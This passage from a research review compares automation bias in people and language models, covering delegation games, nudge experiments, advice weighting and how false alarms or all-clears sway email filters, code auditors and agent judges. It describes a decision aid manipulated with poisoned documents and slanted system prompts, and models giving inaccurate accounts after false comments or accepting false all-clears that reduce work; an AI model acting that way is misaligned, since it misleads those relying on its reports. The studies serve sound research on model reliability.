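- **Third job, if the first failed:** The probability that the partner is good at X falls to 0.25, and the possible reset raises it to 0.35. Delegating would cost 5.88 on average, so the model should pay for the backup.

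The second job is also worth delegating, at an average cost of 2.24. Its result should not affect the third decision, because the partner's ability at Y is independent of its ability at X.

Delegating the first job has a total expected cost of 6.63, compared with 7.54 for buying the backup. Of the 0.91 difference, 0.68 is an immediate saving. The other 0.23 comes from learning how the partner did, which lets the model decide better on the third job.

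### Needless checks

Chu and Huang tested seven models. The table gives their accuracy and their choices in 74 scenarios where they could pay to test one of two partners before work began. Testing was worthwhile in 42 of these scenarios and a waste of money in the other 32.

| Model | Decisions correct | Scenarios with all three decisions correct | Needless tests bought (of 32) | Worthwhile tests skipped (of 42) |
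|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 26 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 13 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 29 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 14 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 21 | 8 |

Overall, the models bought a test in 48% of the cases where they should not have, but skipped one in only 7% of the cases where they needed it. In 61 of the 108 needless purchases, even a free test would have been useless, because its expected effect on later costs was zero.

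Other tests were useful but cost more than they saved. In one scenario, a team working on an archive could test a source for a fee of 0.30, which would reduce its later costs by only 0.046 on average. Six of the seven models, all but Sol, bought the test. This was clearly a mistake, but it raised the total expected cost by only about 2.5%, from 10.009 to 10.262.

By Chu and Huang's calculations, most of the models checked more than was optimal, which is the reverse of complacency. These calculations provide the measure of optimal checking that Moray and Inagaki asked for. Frequent checking was also not a sign of good judgement, since Haiku bought 21 needless tests and skipped the most worthwhile ones.

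The models did respond to evidence about their partners. In another 36 pairs of cases, Chu and Huang changed the partner's history or the rules and asked for a single decision in each case. Sonnet changed or kept its choice correctly in every pair, but both choices were optimal in only 31. In one pair, the best response was to keep the partner on a basic contract after its work passed a check and switch to a performance contract after it failed. Sonnet and Gemini instead chose the performance contract after a pass and an even more protective one, with guaranteed results, after a failure. In Guo and colleagues' terms, this resembles a reliance loss more than a discrimination loss, because the models distinguished good evidence from bad but relied too little on the partner in both cases.

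### Why models may check too much

The scenarios' design may encourage needless checks. The prompt lists each test as an option with a price, so the model only has to name the test it wants. In Liu and Gao's code audits, by contrast, the model usually had to decide for itself to compare a note with the code. The scenarios' rules also state how often partners fail, which reminds the model that they can, and each scenario is too short for a long run of successes to make the model less likely to check.

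Effort may also matter. A person in a cockpit has to take attention away from another task to check a gauge, whereas a model in these scenarios can buy a test with one word. Showing that the test is not worth its price takes several steps of calculation, and a model that skips them may treat the test as a safe default. Chu and Huang did not vary these features, so these explanations are untested.

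Some of their other results suggest that the form of a check matters. In seven matched pairs of scenarios, the model could learn about its partner by buying an audit in one version and by dividing the work so that the results showed who had done well in the other. Sonnet made the best first choice in all seven audit versions and in none of the ordinary-work versions. Qwen made it in all seven audit versions and one ordinary-work version. Sonnet's needless tests therefore do not seem to come from a general tendency to seek information about its partners.

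In one route-planning scenario, two advisers each suggest a route, and the model can reserve one or both. Reserving both has a slightly lower expected cost at first (1.837 against 1.860), but it reveals only whether at least one route worked. Reserving one reveals whether that adviser was right, which improves later decisions and reduces the total expected cost from 9.282 to 8.681. Across 15 scenarios with this kind of trade-off, Sol chose the better long-run option every time, Sonnet once and Haiku never.

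Outside a benchmark, a model is rarely told its partners' exact success rates, and it may not be told when it can check something or what a check would require. The tendency to run too many tests may not carry over. A model could check too often when a prompt offers it a test and still accept a false note that it could have disproved by rereading the code.

### Giving models the exact probabilities

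A model might choose badly because it misjudges how reliable its partner is, or because it uses a correct judgement poorly. To separate these causes, Chu and Huang repeated 24 of the scenarios and gave the models the exact probabilities at every step. In the example with three jobs, the prompt after a successful first job would include figures that put the partner's chance of being good at X at 72.5%, but it would not recommend an action.

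The probabilities helped only a little. Chu and Huang compared each model's decisions with and without them, counting only pairs in which the model had seen the same events and given valid answers both times. Of 396 such pairs, 18 decisions were wrong without the probabilities and right with them, while 10 changed from right to wrong. For Haiku, six decisions improved and five got worse. Most decisions were already correct without the probabilities, so there was little room for improvement. Each model also ran each scenario only once per condition, so some of the changes in both directions may be ordinary variation between runs.

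Qwen seems to be an exception, because it made all three decisions correctly in 20 scenarios, up from 12. But most of its corrected decisions had been wrong at first only because its answer was invalid. Among the 39 pairs with two valid answers, just two decisions improved. The probabilities may have helped Qwen give valid answers more than they helped it decide whom to trust.

Many of the remaining errors therefore seem to come from how models use probabilities rather than how they estimate them. Similarly, reading a description of a phishing detector's reliability raised people's stated trust in it without changing how far they followed it. However, none of the 24 scenarios came from the set in which models bought needless tests, so it remains unknown whether exact probabilities would stop them from doing so. Stating each test's expected savings would be a more direct remedy, since the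 model could then compare them with the fee.

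## Where people and models respond alike and where they differ

The experiments described so far tested people and models on different tasks with different aids, so a gap between their error rates may come from the task. A comparison is fairer when both get the same task and the same corrupted aid, and a few studies have done this or come close.

### People and agents with the same aid

*The Illusion of Choice* (Choi, Ali and colleagues, ICML workshop, 2026) tested both people and AI agents with neutral and manipulated versions of a decision aid. The aid was a language model that looks up documents and answers from them. In the manipulated version, some of the documents were poisoned, and the model was instructed in its system prompt to slant the evidence. People used the aid directly, while the agents used it to decide on someone's behalf. The decisions were artificial and had known right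 answers.

Manipulation lowered accuracy by up to 50 percentage points for people and up to 28 for agents. This suggests that the agents were harder to mislead, but these are the largest drops for each group and may come from different conditions. Accuracy also has less room to fall in a group that starts out less accurate.

The agents corrected their initial decisions after new evidence 93% of the time, compared with 40% for people. They also wrongly reported manipulation in honest aids 48% of the time, compared with 30% for people. Even after a disclosure, only 60% of the people with the manipulated aid recognised the manipulation. If the 30% and 60% figures for people come from the same test, the agents would need to recognise about 77% of manipulated aids to tell them from honest ones as well as people did.

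A larger comparison uses a game that earlier researchers designed for people. In each round, the player chooses among several baskets containing different numbers of prizes. The player can see what each prize is worth but must spend points to reveal how many of each a basket holds. The aim is to choose a valuable basket without spending too many points on information. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) converted the game to text in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* and compared eight models with the original human players. They later extended the comparison to 14 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 families.

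The game included three kinds of cue: a preselected basket, a suggestion to consider a random basket, and a lower price for revealing one of the prizes. *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people took the preselected basket 88% of the time and several models 99% to 100%. People accepted 35% of the random suggestions that came at the start of a round, while the models accepted 62% to 99% in the 2025 version. When the lower price drew attention to a poor prize, people followed it 57% of the time and most models 83% to 100%.

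A model can follow a cue more often than people do without over-trusting it. The preselected basket had the most prizes, so it was usually a good choice. Four models that always took it earned about 180 points per round, slightly more than people's 175. The same models earned 17 to 37 points less without the preselection.

The random suggestions are better evidence of over-trust. Each one pointed to an arbitrary basket, though it did show how many of its most plentiful prize the basket held. Without suggestions, GPT-4o and people both earned 171 points. With early suggestions, GPT-4o earned at most 159, even though it had one more basket to choose from, while people still earned about 172.

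Timing also affected some models more than people. When the suggestion came after the player had chosen a basket, people accepted it 25% of the time, but some models accepted it only 7% to 13% of the time. A model may therefore accept a suggestion too readily before choosing and ignore it afterwards.

According to Dolan, models that reasoned longer behaved more like people, at an estimated 30 to 100 times the cost. But more reasoning may not help with every cue. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), agents chose a preselected product 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% of the time with extensive reasoning, but reasoning made them more susceptible to social influence.

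*The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation* (2024) compared how people and models rated the credibility of medical information. Both sometimes rated misinformation as more credible when it appeared with a more blatant piece of misinformation, but the models did so across more topics and conditions.

### How much weight each gives to advice

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, directly measured how far advice moved a model's opinion, which choices alone don't show. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and recorded the probability it gave each. The researchers then gave it advice from a fictional second model, along with that adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. Gemma could see its first answer in some conditions but not in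 others.

When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would, while agreeing advice moved it only about 1.1 times as far. Suppose Gemma is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to about 63%, so it should keep its answer. A shift 2.58 times as large would reduce its confidence to about 37% and reverse its choice.

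An adviser with 50% accuracy is an even clearer test, because its advice contains no information, and Gemma's prompt included the fact that 50% was chance level. Yet when such an adviser disagreed, Gemma usually switched unless it had been at least 77% confident. Random variation explains some of this, since Gemma also changed its answer when that answer was hidden and it got no advice, but the averages imply that it did so only about one time in eight. With advisers that were 60% and 70% accurate, it usually switched unless its confidence had been above 92% and 96%, respectively.

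People tend to make the opposite mistake. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) summarises research showing that they favour their own opinion even when the advice is good, although they discount an algorithm's advice less than another person's. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, for example, participants usually moved less than halfway towards the advice. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found similar caution when people judged an AI's accuracy. As they saw it succeed or fail, they revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. However, this study measured beliefs about the adviser, while Kumaran and colleagues measured beliefs about the answer.

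The contrast is weaker when the model can see its first answer, a condition closer to that of people, who normally remember theirs. Gemma switched in response to opposing advice 39% of the time when its answer was visible, compared with 85% when it was hidden. With the answer visible, its final confidence in that answer was about 9 points too high on average, rather than 30 points too low. Seeing the answer made Gemma more confident even without advice, which resembles people's tendency to favour a choice because they have made it.

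Models and people also differ in how well they judge their own answers. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave people and models yes-or-no reasoning questions. People were right 66% of the time and estimated that they were right 70% of the time. The five models overestimated their accuracy by 20 percentage points (OpenAI's o1) to 60 (GPT-3.5).

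In a second experiment, people could revise their answers after seeing a model's. Their accuracy rose by 6 or 7 points, but their confidence rose more, so their overconfidence grew by about 4 points. Their overconfidence grew by about 8 points when they also saw how confident the model was. An overconfident aid can therefore make people more accurate but worse at judging how often they are right.

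### The cases side by side

The table compares the main experiments that used false alarms or false all-clears. It leaves out the experiments with calculators and delegated jobs, because they used neither. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Who decided | How often the aid was wrong | Feedback | Could they check the signal? | Effect of false alarms | Effect of false all-clears | Effect on confidence |
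|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in a flight simulator (Skitka) | 12 of 100 events | Only from the instruments | Yes, on the gauges and map | Followed 65% of wrong directions | Missed 41% of unannounced events, against 3% without the aid | – |
| Students watching a gauge (Dixon and colleagues) | 40% of trials | After every trial | Yes, on the gauge | Accepted 35% | Missed 5%, about the same as without the aid | – |
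| People judging emails (Chen and colleagues) | 10% or 40% of emails | For some participants | Partly, by reading the email | Agreed with the detector less | Agreed with the detector more, and too often when it was 60% accurate | – |
| Breast-screening readers (Taib and colleagues) | 28 of 60 cases | None reported | Yes, on the image | Specificity rose from 21% to 39% | Recall fell from 71% to 39% | – |
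| Early-stage radiology residents (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | Half of the estimates | None reported | Yes, in the written findings | – | Correct management of cancers was 48%, against 92% with right estimates | Median confidence in the estimate was 3 out of 5, against 4 for right ones |
| GPT-4o judging emails (Desolda and colleagues) | Always, in the false conditions | None | No | Flagged practically every honest email | Missed about 10% of phishing, the same as with an empty report | Log-loss rose from 0.11 to as much as 15.2 |
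| Models auditing code (Liu and Gao) | Always, on the point that mattered | None | Yes, in the code | No significant loss of accuracy | Detection fell by up to 19 points | – |
| Models grading agents' work (Brown and colleagues) | Always opposed the judge's first verdict | None | Yes, with tools | Reversed 21% to 61% of correct passes | Reversed 5% to 36% of correct fails | Fell from 99% to 70% in one reversed verdict |

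The study designs differ too much to rank people against models. Most of the people used an aid that was usually right, and some learned from its mistakes. The models had an aid that was wrong every time, but they made each decision separately, so they could not learn that it was unreliable.

Differences in counting can also make people look more resistant than they are. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and corrected a wrong one after correct advice in 29. Brown's judges reversed between 11% and 38% of their correct verdicts, depending on the model. But the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, and no harmful reversal was possible in those. The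 experts' rate under wrong advice must therefore have been higher than 7%.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports similarly low figures for an identification task. Members of the public switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice.

One pair of cases in the table has nearly the same task but opposite results. People judging emails agreed more with a detector whose errors were false all-clears, whereas GPT-4o accepted false alarms and mostly resisted false all-clears. The aids differed, as people saw a single label and GPT-4o saw counts of scanner votes. GPT-4o was also much better than people at recognising phishing from the text, so a false all-clear usually contradicted something it had noticed. A person who had noticed nothing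 suspicious had no reason to doubt the all-clear.

### Why false alarms mislead some models and false all-clears others

The results for models also conflict with each other. GPT-4o accepted false alarms about emails, while the code auditors accepted false all-clears. On four of five datasets, false verdicts of failure misled the judges more than false verdicts of success did.

Some scores had more room to fall than others, which may explain some of these differences but not the results for GPT-4o or the judges. A model that already flags almost every item can flag few more after a false alarm. But without reputation data, GPT-4o judged nearly all honest and phishing emails correctly, so it had about as many correct verdicts to lose in each direction. False alarms reversed practically all of its correct verdicts on honest emails, while false all-clears reversed only about a tenth of those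 on phishing emails. Unequal room to fall also does not explain the judges' results, because Brown and colleagues counted reversals as a share of the verdicts that had been correct in each direction.

Some of the variation between code auditors arises because a few of them, such as qwen-plus, flagged most functions anyway, so false alarms could add few more flags. But deepseek-chat could have shifted about as far in either direction, and false all-clears still made it miss more flaws, while false alarms made it mark more patched functions as safe.

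A model's default leaning is another possible explanation. A model might readily accept advice that matches its usual judgment, whether that advice is an alarm or an all-clear. GPT-4o had no strong leaning to begin with, since it flagged 51% of emails in a set that was half phishing. Among the code auditors, models with opposite leanings responded to false notes in similar ways. Without notes, deepseek-chat called 36% of functions vulnerable and deepseek-v4-pro called 79% vulnerable. Both found fewer flaws after false all-clears, though the drop was not significant for deepseek-v4-pro, and false alarms lowered neither model's accuracy.

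Liu and Gao also tested and rejected the idea that models follow evidence that agrees with their leaning. The rates at which verdicts changed seemed to support it at first, but changes to the prompt unrelated to the evidence reversed verdicts at similar rates. Many of the original verdicts were probably close calls that would have changed anyway.

The remaining explanation is that models reject false claims they can check and accept those they cannot. It fits the false alarms well. GPT-4o could not verify the scanner votes from an email, and the judges received a verdict of failure without a specific defect to look for. The code auditors received an alarm that a particular check was missing, and they could find that check in the code.

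This explanation fits the false all-clears less well. GPT-4o could verify neither harmless nor malicious votes, but it largely ignored the harmless ones. When deepseek-chat only had to check the notes, it refuted false alarms and false all-clears about equally often, but in the audits it disputed the false alarms much more often.

How much a model has to check to refute a claim may matter, and so may whether the claim prompts it to check. An email is phishing if one thing about it is fraudulent, and a piece of work fails if it misses one requirement. A general alarm is therefore hard to refute, because the problem could be anywhere, while one visible defect refutes a general all-clear. When the claim is about a single detail, an alarm is easier to refute than an all-clear.

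| Claim | What would refute it | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Something is wrong with this item | Checking everything and finding no problem | GPT-4o accepted nearly all such claims, and the judges reversed many correct passes |
| This item is fine | One visible defect | GPT-4o still flagged about 90% of phishing, and the judges kept most of their correct fails |
| This particular check is missing | Finding the check | The code auditors rejected an estimated 70% to 81% |
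| This particular check is present | Reading the cited line and finding no adequate check elsewhere | The code auditors rejected an estimated 43% to 50% |

This account fits most of the results, but it is post hoc, and at least one dataset contradicts it. On SWE-Bench, false verdicts of success did more damage than false verdicts of failure, perhaps partly because the passing tests in the record made success look plausible.

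The account also leaves out how much evidence a signal provides. GPT-4o, for example, had some reason to give malicious votes more weight than harmless ones. An experimenter could separate these influences by giving one model the same functions with four kinds of false note, two about the whole function and two about a single line, and describing the tool as equally reliable each time.

### What "inherits" could mean

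The claim that models inherit automation bias could mean that they make the same errors as people, that they make them for the same reason, or that they learned them from people, and each of these needs different evidence.

In the experiments, both people and models followed wrong advice despite better evidence and missed problems after a false all-clear. Both can also give misleading accounts of their decisions. The pilots "remembered" signs of a fire that had not been there, and after a radiologist's false comment, Opus 5 reported that a diaphragm had lost its curve. But the errors differ in detail. People usually give advice too little weight, while Gemma gave opposing advice too much weight when it could not see its first answer. Some models also responded far more strongly than people to the timing of a suggestion.

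The evidence for a shared cause is weaker. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention, and participants in Parasuraman's simulation caught failures easily when they had nothing else to do. Fatigue and divided attention have no clear equivalent in a model that judges one case at a time.

The nearest equivalent in models to a busy pilot's workload may be a limit on reasoning. Liu and Gao describe the auditors' acceptance of all-clears as a failure to look, and models that reasoned for longer in the basket game resisted unhelpful cues better. But a model that reasons briefly is not saving effort for another task, as a busy pilot is. A lack of effort also cannot explain why Brown's judges deferred after checking thoroughly. An agent that handles many jobs in one long session might be a closer match to a pilot, but none of the experiments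 in the table tested one.

Attention isn't the only cause of automation bias in people either. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure made the experts' errors larger but did not make automation bias more frequent. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on their own kind of work, while many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly. Models aren't paid to finish quickly, so this cause doesn't obviously apply to them.

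People may also follow an automated system because they think its judgement is better than their own, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. The same could be true of models. Brown's judge gave more weight to a claim from an expert than to the same claim from another language model, so its estimate of the source affected its decision.

The third meaning, that models learned the tendency from people, is plausible but largely untested. *Bias Beware* (2025) calls it a "natural hypothesis" that models pick up human biases from their training text. Bo and colleagues found some indirect support in their 2024 tests, where models tended to prefer human experts most on the same tasks as people do.

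A shared bias does not prove this, because two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons. Sun and colleagues also point out that biased training data does not always produce an equally biased model. They cite theoretical work in which human prejudice against a group makes an AI trained on the resulting data less biased against that group. In their own experiment, the models were far more overconfident than people, and how unsure they were on each question had little to do with how unsure people were (correlation 0.08). If the models had copied people's judgement of their own answers, their confidence should have been much closer to people's.

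Human writing could still be a source of the models' overconfidence, because people may write mostly about what they feel sure of. When Sun's participants were completely certain of an answer, they were right only 81% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 at the same level of confidence.

Later training is another possible source. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people may prefer answers that agree with them. Cherep and colleagues suggest this could be one reason for the models' sensitivity to cues. Liu and Gao suggest a model trained to be agreeable might also accept statements that reduce its work, such as an all-clear. If so, the model would have learned deference from people's preferences, even if its raters were not prone to automation bias.

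The tendency changed between model generations. The smaller models that Bo and colleagues tested in 2024 often bet on a worse algorithm over a better human, while those they tested in 2026 almost never did. Both generations learned from large amounts of human writing, so exposure to it does not make that error inevitable. But the newer models differed in size, data and training methods, and the comparison cannot show which of these caused the change. A direct test would give the same false signals to one model before and after each stage of its training, and to copies trained on different text or different human ratings.
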